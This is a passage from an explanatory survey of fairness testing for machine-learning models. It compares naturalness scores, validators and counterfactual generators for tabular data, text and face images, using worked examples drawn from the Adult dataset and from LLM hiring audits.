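The composition test could help explain why TabChange lost the comparison on ACS. If records came back at a distance of about 4 even when their sex stayed the same, the problem would be the reconstruction, not the edit. Some newer editing methods pass this test by design. For example, *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) proves that its method returns the original record exactly when the attribute is unchanged.

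Testers need the results for composition, reversibility and effectiveness together. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a useless model that always returns its input gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. A plain flip does too, and it also passes a basic test of effectiveness because the entry for sex has changed. For tabular data, the tester should therefore also check whether related entries such as "Husband" have changed with it. A method that passes every test may still give the wrong counterpart, and *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that these tests are not evidence of causal validity. Simulations like Majumdar's can measure errors in the counterparts directly, but only where somebody has written down the true equations.

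Needless changes can alter the verdict of a fairness test. If the cleaner's counterpart is a "Wife" who works 40 hours a week as a clerk, a different prediction may be due to her hours or job rather than her sex. A tester could reduce this problem by decoding the cleaner's code twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and comparing those two records. Many of the rebuilding errors would then affect both records, although neither would describe the real cleaner. *TabChange* does not report running a classifier on its pairs, so nobody yet knows whether its counterparts produce fewer false alarms or missed violations than a plain flip.

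## Measuring naturalness automatically

The valid counterfactual rate checks realism only through mined rules, and its value depends on which methods are compared. Other automatic scores compare generated records with real ones directly. Some rate a whole set of records, and others rate one record at a time.

*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) uses "validity" to mean whether each row obeys the rules of the data, and "fidelity" to mean how closely the whole set matches the real distribution. A tester estimating how often a bank's applicants would face discrimination needs a score for the whole set, because the estimate depends on the mix of people in it. Deciding whether to show a developer a particular case requires a score for that case.

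Neither kind of score can replace the other. If 900 of 1,000 generated applicants are widows in their seventies, every record may be valid while the set has poor fidelity. A set with good fidelity can also contain impossible people. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) points out that a perfect match to error-free real data would exclude such people, but generators only approximate the real distribution.

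### Average Tabular Naturalness

Xiao and colleagues rated their sets of discriminatory instances with a score they call Average Tabular Naturalness (ATN). It gives equal weight to single columns and to pairs of columns:

ATN = ½ × (average score of the columns + average score of the pairs).

The scores in the two averages come from SDMetrics, a software library by the synthetic data project SDV. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

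- SDV's *TVComplement* applies to columns of categories. It equals 1 − ½ Σ|r − s|, where r and s are the shares of each value in the real and generated data.
- SDV's *KSComplement* applies to columns of numbers. It equals 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 60% of real people and 45% of generated people are under 40, and no other age shows a larger gap, the score is 0.85.
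- SDV's *CorrelationSimilarity* applies to pairs of number columns. It equals 1 − |r − s|/2, where r and s are now the two correlations. Correlations of 0.5 and 0.1 give a score of 0.80.
- SDV's *ContingencySimilarity* applies to all other pairs. It uses the formula for categories on combinations of values, such as "female" with "Wife", after sorting any numbers into ranges.

Suppose 67% of the people in the real data are men and 33% are women, while a generator produces equal numbers of each. Both shares are off by 0.17, so the sex column scores 1 − ½ × (0.17 + 0.17) = 0.83.

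A two-column version of the Adult dataset shows how the parts combine. The table compares the real data with two sets of 100 people. The balanced set contains equal numbers of men and women drawn from the real data. The shuffled set has the right number of people for each sex and each relationship, but relationships are assigned without regard to sex.

| Sex and relationship | Real data | Balanced set | Shuffled set |
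|---|---|---|---|
| Male, "Husband" | 40 | 30 | 27 |
| Male, "Wife" | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Male, other | 27 | 20 | 37 |
| Female, "Husband" | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Female, "Wife" | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Female, other | 28 | 42 | 18 |

| Score | Balanced set | Shuffled set |
|---|---|---|
| Sex column | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Relationship column | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Pair | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| ATN | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The shuffled set gets a higher ATN than the balanced set, even though it contains 16 impossible people and everyone in the balanced set is real. One reason is that the balanced set's 50/50 sex split lowers both halves of the ATN formula, because a pair of category columns can never score higher than either column alone. A tester who chose equal numbers on purpose should reweight the real data to 50/50 before comparing.

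Contradictions lower ATN even less when the dataset has more columns. The version of Adult that Xiao and colleagues used has 13 columns, which form 78 pairs. If one pair scores 0.74 instead of 1, ATN falls by only 0.002. Breaking the link between sex and relationship would probably also lower the scores of a few other pairs, such as sex and marital status, but the total loss could still be small.

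Pairs that are unrelated in the real data can also raise the average. Two numeric columns with no correlation in either dataset score 1, and a generator that completely loses a real correlation of 0.4 still scores 0.80. SDV recommends counting only pairs whose real correlation is at least 0.4. In a January 2026 release, SDV (2026) changed its standard quality report to ignore pairs with no trend in the real data. The ATN formula from 2023 has no such filter.

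The score doesn't measure relations among three or more columns. If sex depends on phone and car ownership together but on neither alone, a generator could fail to reproduce that relation and still score perfectly on every pair.

These gaps matter in practice. In *Evaluating Inter-Column Logical Relationships in Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, Long, Xu and Brintrup (2025) tested older and newer generators on an industrial dataset and found that they often broke logical relations, such as geographic hierarchies and the order of events. *LLM-TabLogic* (2025) presents a generator meant to preserve such relations. It uses the same four scores for columns and column pairs as ATN, but checks the logical relations separately.

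### How the generators compare

For each generator, Xiao and colleagues drew as many discriminatory instances as the original dataset has records, computed ATN, and averaged it over ten such draws. They lifted the one-hour limit for generators that had found too few instances. The table shows the results on neural networks across the seven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute.

| Generator | Access to the network | Average ATN | Lowest | Highest |
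|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG | outputs only | 48.6% | 41.8% | 55.5% |
| ExpGA | outputs only | 55.3% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| Aequitas | outputs only | 58.3% | 46.2% | 69.5% |
| EIDIG | gradients | 69.0% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| ADF | gradients | 69.1% | 63.8% | 74.4% |
| NeuronFair | gradients | 69.4% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| LIMI | outputs only | 81.3% | 80.1% | 82.9% |

LIMI had the highest score in all seven tasks. Its lead over the next best generator ranged from about 6 percentage points on German Credit to 17 for age on Adult. When Xiao and colleagues varied two sensitive attributes at once, LIMI again scored highest, with 82.4% compared with 67.2% for ADF, the runner-up.

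The ranking is convincing, but an ATN of 81% doesn't mean that 81% of LIMI's people are realistic. A score of 100% isn't a sensible target either, because discriminatory instances are a selected group. Real people whose prediction changes after a plain flip would also score below 100% if they differed from the rest of the population, for instance by having incomes closer to the threshold. Computing their ATN would show how high a generator could reasonably score.

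These scores also cover only the base instances. In the two-column example, flipping everyone's sex in the real data would turn 40 men into female "Husbands" and five women into male "Wives". The original records have an ATN of 1, while their flipped counterparts have an ATN of about 0.69. A tester should therefore score the base instances and their counterparts separately.

### Telling generated records from real ones

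Training a classifier to separate generated records from real ones is another way to score a set. The tester mixes the two kinds, trains the classifier on part of the mixture and tests it on the rest. The result is an AUC, here the chance that a random generated record looks more artificial to the classifier than a random real one. SDV's *Detection* converts this into a score:

score = 1 − (2 × max(AUC, 0.5) − 1).

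If the classifier can only guess, the AUC is 0.5 and the score is 1. An AUC of 0.75 gives a score of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 0. In *Experiments And Reproduce*, the online supplement to LIMI, LIMI's records were the hardest to detect on average for both classifiers that Xiao and colleagues tried, which is consistent with the ATN results.

Unlike ATN, a classifier can use relations among many columns at once. But according to SDV, the score depends heavily on the type of classifier, as the two-column example shows.

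| Detection score | Balanced set | Shuffled set |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Best possible classifier | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Logistic regression adds a weight for "female" to a separate weight for "Husband". Both values are exactly as common in the shuffled set as in the real data, so neither weight helps, and the classifier misses all 16 impossible people. A classifier that can learn combinations would detect that "female" and "Husband" never occur together in real records. Testers should include at least one such classifier.

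### Scoring a single record

The simplest naturalness score for a record is its distance to the nearest real record. Xiao and colleagues report that LIMI's records were closer to real ones on average than those of other generators, especially on Adult, Bank Marketing and MEPS. However, an exact copy of a real record has a distance of zero and adds nothing to the test, so a very small average distance isn't necessarily good.

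A tester can also measure the share of constraints a record satisfies. This is a poor measure when the rules have no exceptions, because a record of a female "Husband" that breaks one rule out of 100 would score 99% and still be impossible. *TabChange* instead requires a record to satisfy every mined rule. This is the right standard for rules without exceptions, but it can reject a real person's record for breaking one mined rule that holds only by coincidence in the data.

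Validators replace the rules with a generative model. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) trained a variational autoencoder on the same images as the network they were testing. The autoencoder estimates how probable an image is given its latent code. Images like the training data tend to get a high probability, and the validator rejects any image whose probability is below a threshold.

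They applied it to pictures of handwritten digits and house numbers from three test generators. On average, it classified 42% of the pictures as invalid, including every picture from one generator. The same method would work on tables, although their experiments don't show how well.

### Where to set the threshold

Dola and colleagues chose their threshold with the help of a second dataset that is clearly invalid. For handwritten digits, they used pictures of clothes. They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which combines precision (the share of rejected inputs that are really invalid) with recall (the share of invalid inputs that the validator rejects):

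F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For a table of loan applicants, the tester could build the invalid set by breaking real records, for example by pairing "female" with "Husband". Suppose the tester has 1,000 real and 1,000 broken records and tries three thresholds.

| Threshold | Real records rejected | Broken records rejected | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
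| Lenient | 20 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Medium | 50 | 900 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Strict | 200 | 980 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The F-measure favours the medium threshold, which rejects one in 20 records of real people. Which threshold scores best depends on how the tester corrupted the records. If the corrupted records are all absurd, such as 300-year-old borrowers, a very lenient threshold will score well but later let subtler contradictions through.

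Dola and colleagues' digit validator wrongly rejected 0.3% of real digits and wrongly accepted 1.4% of clothing images. When the valid images were house numbers and the invalid ones were pictures of animals and vehicles, the error rates rose to 2.4% and 6.2%. They chose these datasets partly because generative models can fail badly on others. For instance, a model trained on the animal and vehicle pictures can assign a higher probability to house numbers than to pictures of animals and vehicles.

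SelfOracle, a validator originally built for self-driving cars, needs no invalid data. The tester chooses what share of real inputs the validator may wrongly reject, fits a probability distribution to the autoencoder's errors on the training data, and sets the threshold so that this share of the distribution lies above it. This controls how many real inputs the validator rejects, but doesn't show how many invalid ones it accepts.

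### Whether the scores agree with people

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared both validators with human judgement. They used five generators to make pictures of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects, and recruited 220 people online. Two people looked at each picture and either named what it showed or said that it didn't belong. The researchers discarded pictures on which the two disagreed.

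The validators matched the human verdict 78% of the time on average. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but a validator that accepted every picture would have averaged about 88%, because people accepted most of them.

| Validator | Wrongly rejected, out of 819 pictures people accepted | Correctly rejected, out of 95 pictures people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dola and colleagues' | 216 (26%) | 40 (42%) |
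| SelfOracle | 107 (13%) | 29 (31%) |

All 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections were house numbers from one generator, and it rejected 75 of that generator's 76 pictures. It missed the other 65 pictures that people had rejected.

Both validators rejected many digits that people could read easily, because the digits had slight noise behind them and real pictures in the dataset have a plain black background. With everyday objects, they made the opposite mistake and accepted every picture, including some that people saw as an incoherent patchwork, because each small part resembled something in the training data. A validator for tables could make the same mistake with a female "Husband", since both entries are common and only the combination is wrong.

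Even so, the 78% can't be carried over to tabular data. Judging a loan application takes some knowledge of lending, whereas anyone can recognise a digit. Riccio and Tonella also asked whether people could recognise the picture, not whether it looked natural. They note that a heavily edited photograph of a dog may be recognisable but still look unrealistic.

A small class survey in *FairLay-ML* did use tabular data. In it, 17 students started with a man's record from the Adult dataset for which the model predicted a high income. They changed the sex to female and could edit up to seven features to create a believable woman for whom the model would predict a low income. Nine students succeeded, with between two and seven changes. Other students then gave 12 reviews of these nine records.

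The edited person was accepted as valid in all 12 reviews, but in six she was judged not close enough to the original man, for example because her education had changed. The students also disagreed about what counted as close. Some thought changing the country of origin went too far, while most tried changing the person's race to Black, often believing that this kept the record close to the original. If the prediction for a Black woman differs from the prediction for a white man, the difference can't be attributed to sex alone.

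The survey is too small to give reliable rates, and the reviewers apparently saw no deliberately impossible people, so their unanimous approval doesn't show that they would have spotted one. The survey does suggest that people judge validity and proximity separately. Riccio and Tonella found something similar with pictures of house numbers, where on average only 38% of the pictures that people accepted still showed the original digit. An automatic check on a fairness test therefore needs to measure both proximity and naturalness.

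### Generators tuned to the score

A generator can search for inputs with a high naturalness score. Dola and colleagues took an existing generator, which looks for pictures that a network misclassifies, and added the validator's probability to the quantity it maximises. The new version produced 5.6 times as many valid digits and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers, and the time per valid picture fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

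The autoencoder that classified all of its pictures as valid had also guided the search, so the generator may have learned either to make better pictures or to exploit that autoencoder's mistakes. Another of their experiments shows how widely validators can disagree. For digits from one generator, the autoencoder rejected from under 1% to 46%, depending on the network under test, while a validator built on a different generative model rejected all of them. Checking the tuned generator's pictures with that second validator would have been a stronger test.

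LIMI has a milder version of the same problem, because the detection test does the same job as the critic that CTGAN trains against. CTGAN also learned from the dataset that ATN uses as its reference. To make the comparison fairer, a tester can set aside some real records before training the generator and use only those for scoring. A generator that had memorised its training data would then lose much of its advantage on distance.

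### Rare people and impossible people

Scores based on density or distance measure how unusual a record is, but a real person's record can be more unusual than an impossible one. If each category has its own column of zeros and ones, a female "Husband" whose record otherwise matches a real man's is at a distance of 1.41 from his. A real woman whose occupation and native country both differ from those in the most similar record is at a distance of 2 from it. Any threshold that rejects the female "Husband" will therefore also reject the real woman.

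Small groups are likely to suffer most, because the model has few examples from which to learn what is normal for them. Suppose a tester allows a validator to reject 1% of real people. Wives make up about 5% of the Adult training file, so if all the rejected people were wives, the validator would reject a fifth of them. It could reject every member of a group that makes up 1% of the file and still be within the limit.

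Mined rules can have the same effect. If 99% of the nurses in a dataset are women, the miner might produce a rule that nurses are female. The rule would then reject the male counterpart created by flipping a female nurse's sex. If the bank's model penalises male nurses, the filter would remove the pairs that could have revealed it. Something like this may explain why so many plain flips for age on German Credit broke the rules in *TabChange*.

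Testers can measure this error by applying the validator or the rules to real records held out from training and mining. They should compare rejection rates between men and women and across races and age groups, and set separate thresholds if the rates differ. *TabChange* gives no such breakdown for its rules, so readers can't tell from its results which groups the rules excluded.

It is safer to reject a record only when its entries contradict each other by definition, as "female" and "Husband" do in Adult, and to use density to sort the rest. Suppose a model discriminates against 5% of typical applicants and 20% of unusual ones, who make up a twentieth of the total. Discarding the unusual applicants would lower the overall rate only from 5.75% to 5%, but it would hide the group that the model treats worst from the tester.

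## Realistic fairness tests for text and image models

A CV has no column for sex, but a hiring model can infer it from clues anywhere in the document, such as a first name, a pronoun, a women's college or a year of maternity leave. To test whether the model would treat a female candidate differently if she were a man, a tester has to find all the clues and change them together.

Changing one detail in a sentence or photograph can make it contradict another, as with the female "Husband". A tester can list a table's columns and their allowed values, but sentences and photographs have no such list, so testers have to check grammar, meaning or what a picture shows. Language models add another difficulty because many answer with a paragraph instead of a yes or no, and two paragraphs can differ for harmless reasons.

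### How a word swap goes wrong

The text version of a plain flip replaces a word such as "man" with "woman" and compares the model's outputs. This can break the grammar. "Her" should become "his" in "her report" but "him" in "I called her", so a word list that always replaces "her" with "his" will produce "I called his".

*HInter* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) tries to catch such errors automatically. It swaps words about race, gender and body in legal documents and film reviews, then parses the old and new texts and compares each word's part of speech and grammatical relations. It allows small differences, such as "man" becoming "disabled man", but otherwise discards the whole text if even one sentence doesn't match.

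The check discarded 97.58% of 132 million altered texts. To measure how many false alarms this prevented, Souani and colleagues also ran discarded texts through 16 models trained on legal tasks. About 8.4 million altered texts changed a model's output, and 91% of those had failed the check. The researchers count all of that 91% as false alarms.

That is probably too high, because a text can fail the check and still make sense. In samples scored by the writing tool Grammarly, the discarded texts averaged 73.4 and their originals 78.4, a gap too small to suggest that nearly all the discarded texts were nonsense.

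The check also accepts swaps that keep the grammar but change the facts. One film review predicts that British moviegoers will recognise an actor from Cannon and Ball, a British comedy duo. Replacing "British" with "Pakistani" keeps the sentence grammatical but makes it much less likely to be true. Another review says that not many people have seen *The Aristocats* and calls it "so funny and cute". The tool changed "people" to "non-masculine people" and "cute" to "manly". GPT-3.5 still classified the review as positive after either swap alone, but as negative after both. The paper presents this as hidden bias, but the classification may also have changed because the doubly altered review is odd. It praises a cartoon about cats as manly just after saying that few non-masculine people have seen it.

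In a long document, the contradiction may be pages away from the swapped word. Suppose a tester changes "Maria" to "Mark" on a CV and corrects every pronoun. The CV still lists a degree from a women's college, which a parser won't flag because each sentence is grammatical. Deleting the college would leave Mark without a degree, so the tester has to substitute a comparable college. Employers may not rate the two colleges equally, so this substitution is more like adjusting a salary than changing "Husband" to "Wife".

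### Templates and grammars

Testers can avoid hidden clues by writing the sentences themselves. A template is a sentence with blanks for words such as "Christian" or "teacher". A grammar is more flexible because each blank can lead to further choices. In *ASTRAEA* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2022), for example, a subject can be a noun or a pronoun, a noun can be an occupation, a religion or a name, and an occupation can be "the farmer" or "the CEO". The program builds a sentence from these rules, then changes only the sensitive word.

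One of its pairs was "The CEO feels enraged" and "The cleaner feels enraged". Google's sentiment service scored the first at −0.7 and the second at +0.6, on a scale where negative numbers mean negative feelings. This is a convincing violation because rage is a negative feeling whatever the person's job.

Across 18 language systems, ASTRAEA found about 102,000 violations in 573,000 tests. The program can produce only the combinations that the grammar's rules allow, so whoever writes the grammar is responsible for validity. Soremekun and colleagues checked the sentences with Grammarly, which gave them an average score of 97.4. They treat this score as the percentage of valid sentences, although it does not measure that. They also asked 205 people to rate how sensible 30 sentences were on a scale from 1 to 10. ASTRAEA's 20 sentences averaged 6.3, and the ten human-written ones averaged 7.8.

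The sentences that had exposed violations scored slightly higher than those that had not, 6.5 versus 6.1. So there is no sign that the violations came from the strangest sentences, though the sample included only ten of each kind.

Even a valid pair may not have an agreed right answer. When BERT, an early language model, filled the gap in a sentence about a doctor returning to "[MASK] hometown", it gave "his" a probability of 70%, while for a nurse it gave "her" 69%. Soremekun and colleagues note that about 44% of US doctors are women, and that the right answer depends on whether the model should reflect such statistics or treat the sexes equally. BERT's probability of "his" for the doctor was too high by either standard.

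### GenFair: partition, mutate and push to the limits

*GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) aims for more varied tests than templates or grammars provide. It starts from 15 templates and changes the resulting sentences in stages. Its running example is a middle-aged Hispanic woman who is a senior engineer, has no children, is short of money and wants career advice.

1. Partitioning divides each attribute into classes and tries values from different classes. The engineer becomes Asian.
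2. Mutation strengthens, negates or replaces a detail. "Financial hardship" becomes "severe financial hardship".
3. Boundary analysis moves attributes to their extremes. She becomes a young beginner.
4. A final rule creates the counterpart, and the tool compares the tone of the model's two answers, such as happy, sad or angry. A difference that the rule does not allow counts as a fault.

The counterpart in the example is a young Asian man who is a senior engineer in financial hardship. Besides his sex, his seniority has changed and his hardship is no longer severe, so good career advice for the two people should differ.

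Another rule changes the meaning even more. It turns a male nurse who "is recognized" for exceptional care into a female nurse who "is not recognized" for it, but still requires the model to respond to both sentences in the same tone. A less cheerful response to the second sentence would correctly reflect its meaning.

Srinivasan and Abdel compared 7,000 starting sentences from each of three methods. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Lower perplexity and higher coherence are better.

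| Method | Faults, GPT-4 | Faults, Llama 3 | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenFair | 73% | 69% | 291 | 0.70 |
| Templates | 54% | 51% | 116 | 0.81 |
| ASTRAEA-style grammar | 39% | 36% | 6,722 | 0.34 |

GenFair found the most faults, but its sentences were less fluent and less coherent than those from simple templates. It uses these scores only to describe the finished tests, not to remove incoherent sentences. The very poor score in the last row is weak evidence about the original ASTRAEA because the researchers wrote their own version, with a sentence pattern that can produce phrases like "an teacher from an low-income".

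Some of these pairs ought to get different answers, so the 73% is not an estimate of how often GPT-4 is unfair. Some of the differences could also be random. The paper gives the models' temperature, a setting that controls randomness, as 0.7 in one place and 0 in another. At 0.7, the same prompt can get different answers, so the tester should send each prompt twice and measure how often the tone of the answer changes.

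### CAFFE: prompts written by a language model

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the test prompts. Its framework, CAFFE, starts from 1,508 pairs of sentences about stereotypes. GPT-4o mini reduces each pair to a topic, such as emotional sensitivity, and two groups, such as gay men and straight men. It then writes 12 pairs of prompts for each kind of request, such as a question or a request for advice. Twelve was enough for most topics, because further prompts added almost no new vocabulary.

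Two of the researchers checked all 1,508 topics and groups by hand and corrected those that misrepresented the original sentences. The team reviewed only some of the finished prompts, so no one checked most of the pairs given to the models.

CAFFE reports a violation if the similarity between the two answers is below 0.9. The result depends heavily on how it measures similarity. On a sample of 10,858 pairs, a method based on which words occur together found violations in 75% of GPT-4o mini's pairs, 89% of Mistral-7B's and 93% of Llama 2's. A method based on BERT found them in fewer than 10% of pairs for every model.

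Parziale and colleagues chose the first method because it found the most violations. But they had no independent judgement of which pairs were unfair, so the method may just be more sensitive to wording. Their main experiment used 54,288 pairs, and between 71% and 99% failed, depending on the model and the task.

Many of those answers probably should differ. One pair of questions is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men, and a good answer about gay men might discuss stigma that straight men do not face. Parziale and colleagues accept that differing answers can be appropriate and leave that judgment to the tester. A tester would get clearer evidence from requests where the group is irrelevant, such as correcting the spelling in a cover letter.

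### Excluding incompatible features before the text exists

Work on testing in-car assistants offers a better way to control what a language model writes. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes each test as a short list of features, such as the kind of place a driver wants, the type of food and the tone of the request. A search combines and alters these lists, which can produce a request for a car repair shop that serves Italian food. A rule removes the food type before a language model turns the list into a sentence. Another rule prevents a request from being both polite and very bossy.

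The work studies failures in general, not fairness specifically. Its guided searches found substantially more failures than random testing in nearly all of 18 set-ups, over more than a million tests. But its rules would transfer easily to fairness testing, because they work like the implications that testers write for tables. For a CV, the features could include the candidate's sex, first name, college and career breaks, with a rule that men did not attend a women's college.

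For a fairness test, the rule should replace the college instead of removing it, or the man would have fewer qualifications than the woman. The language model should also write the CV only once, with blanks for the details that depend on sex. If it wrote the two CVs separately, one might be better written, and the hiring model could reasonably rate it higher. The tester could then remove the name and pronouns and check whether another model can still predict the candidate's sex.

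### What name swaps show about current models

Most audits of language models in hiring make a smaller change and swap only the candidate's name. Correspondence studies use the same swap to test employers. In the best-known US study, applications with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

Many current models are biased in the opposite direction from earlier ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each. Only one favoured names typical of White applicants, and it also favoured men. The rates that GenFair and CAFFE report for GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Llama 2 are therefore a poor guide to models released since.

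Other results also favor women, with exceptions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, describes earlier work in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. It adds that the direction of the bias may depend on how the tester frames the task and on gendered wording in the job advertisement. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, a large experiment found higher scores for women's names but lower scores for Black men's names. In India, one study found that models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often. Another study there changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect of caste, region or gender.

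Some of this disagreement may come from the test itself. *Can AI Judge You?* cites a 2026 experiment in which ties and preferences for one position in the list were about as large as the demographic effects. Suppose a model ignores sex but picks the first CV 60% of the time. If the tester always puts the woman first, the model will appear to prefer women by 60 to 40. Testing every pair in both orders removes this error.

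### Changing the apparent gender of a face

Photographs don't even have a word to swap. Xiao and colleagues therefore extended LIMI, their generator for tables, so that it could edit faces through the latent space of an image generator. LIMI still looks for cases near a boundary fitted to the tested model's predictions. For faces, it also fits a second boundary, which separates codes for male faces from codes for female ones. It then reflects each code z across this gender boundary:

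z′ = z − 2(w·z + b)w,

where w and b now describe the gender boundary and w has length 1. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, the code z = (3, 4) is 4 units from the boundary. Moving it back 8 units gives z′ = (−1.8, −2.4), which is 4 units away on the other side. A face that looks strongly male should become one that looks equally strongly female.

Xiao and colleagues tested a smile detector trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In an hour, LIMI found about 5,000 discriminatory cases among 50,000. In the published examples, the detector classifies the men as not smiling and their female counterparts as smiling, and the researchers conclude that it favours women.

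This test can mislead because the edit may change more than gender. The second boundary can depend on any difference between the male and female faces, including hair and make-up. If the women in the photographs smile more often, it can depend on smiling too, and the edit may turn up the corners of the mouth. The female face would then be smiling more, and the detector would be right to treat it differently. LIMI's search makes this error more likely because it picks faces that are borderline for the detector, where a slight change of expression is enough to change the result.

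As with a counterpart's salary, it is an open question how much hair and make-up should change along with the sensitive attribute. A change of expression, however, is clearly an error, because the detector is supposed to measure expression. Xiao and colleagues report no check for this error, and an image validator would not catch it, since a picture of a smiling woman is normal.

The most direct solution is to show people the faces one at a time, ask whether each person is smiling, and keep only the pairs in which both faces get the same answer. A tester could also fit a direction for smiling and remove it from w before editing. That direction has to be fitted to human labels, because removing one fitted to the detector's own predictions could also remove the bias that the test is meant to find.
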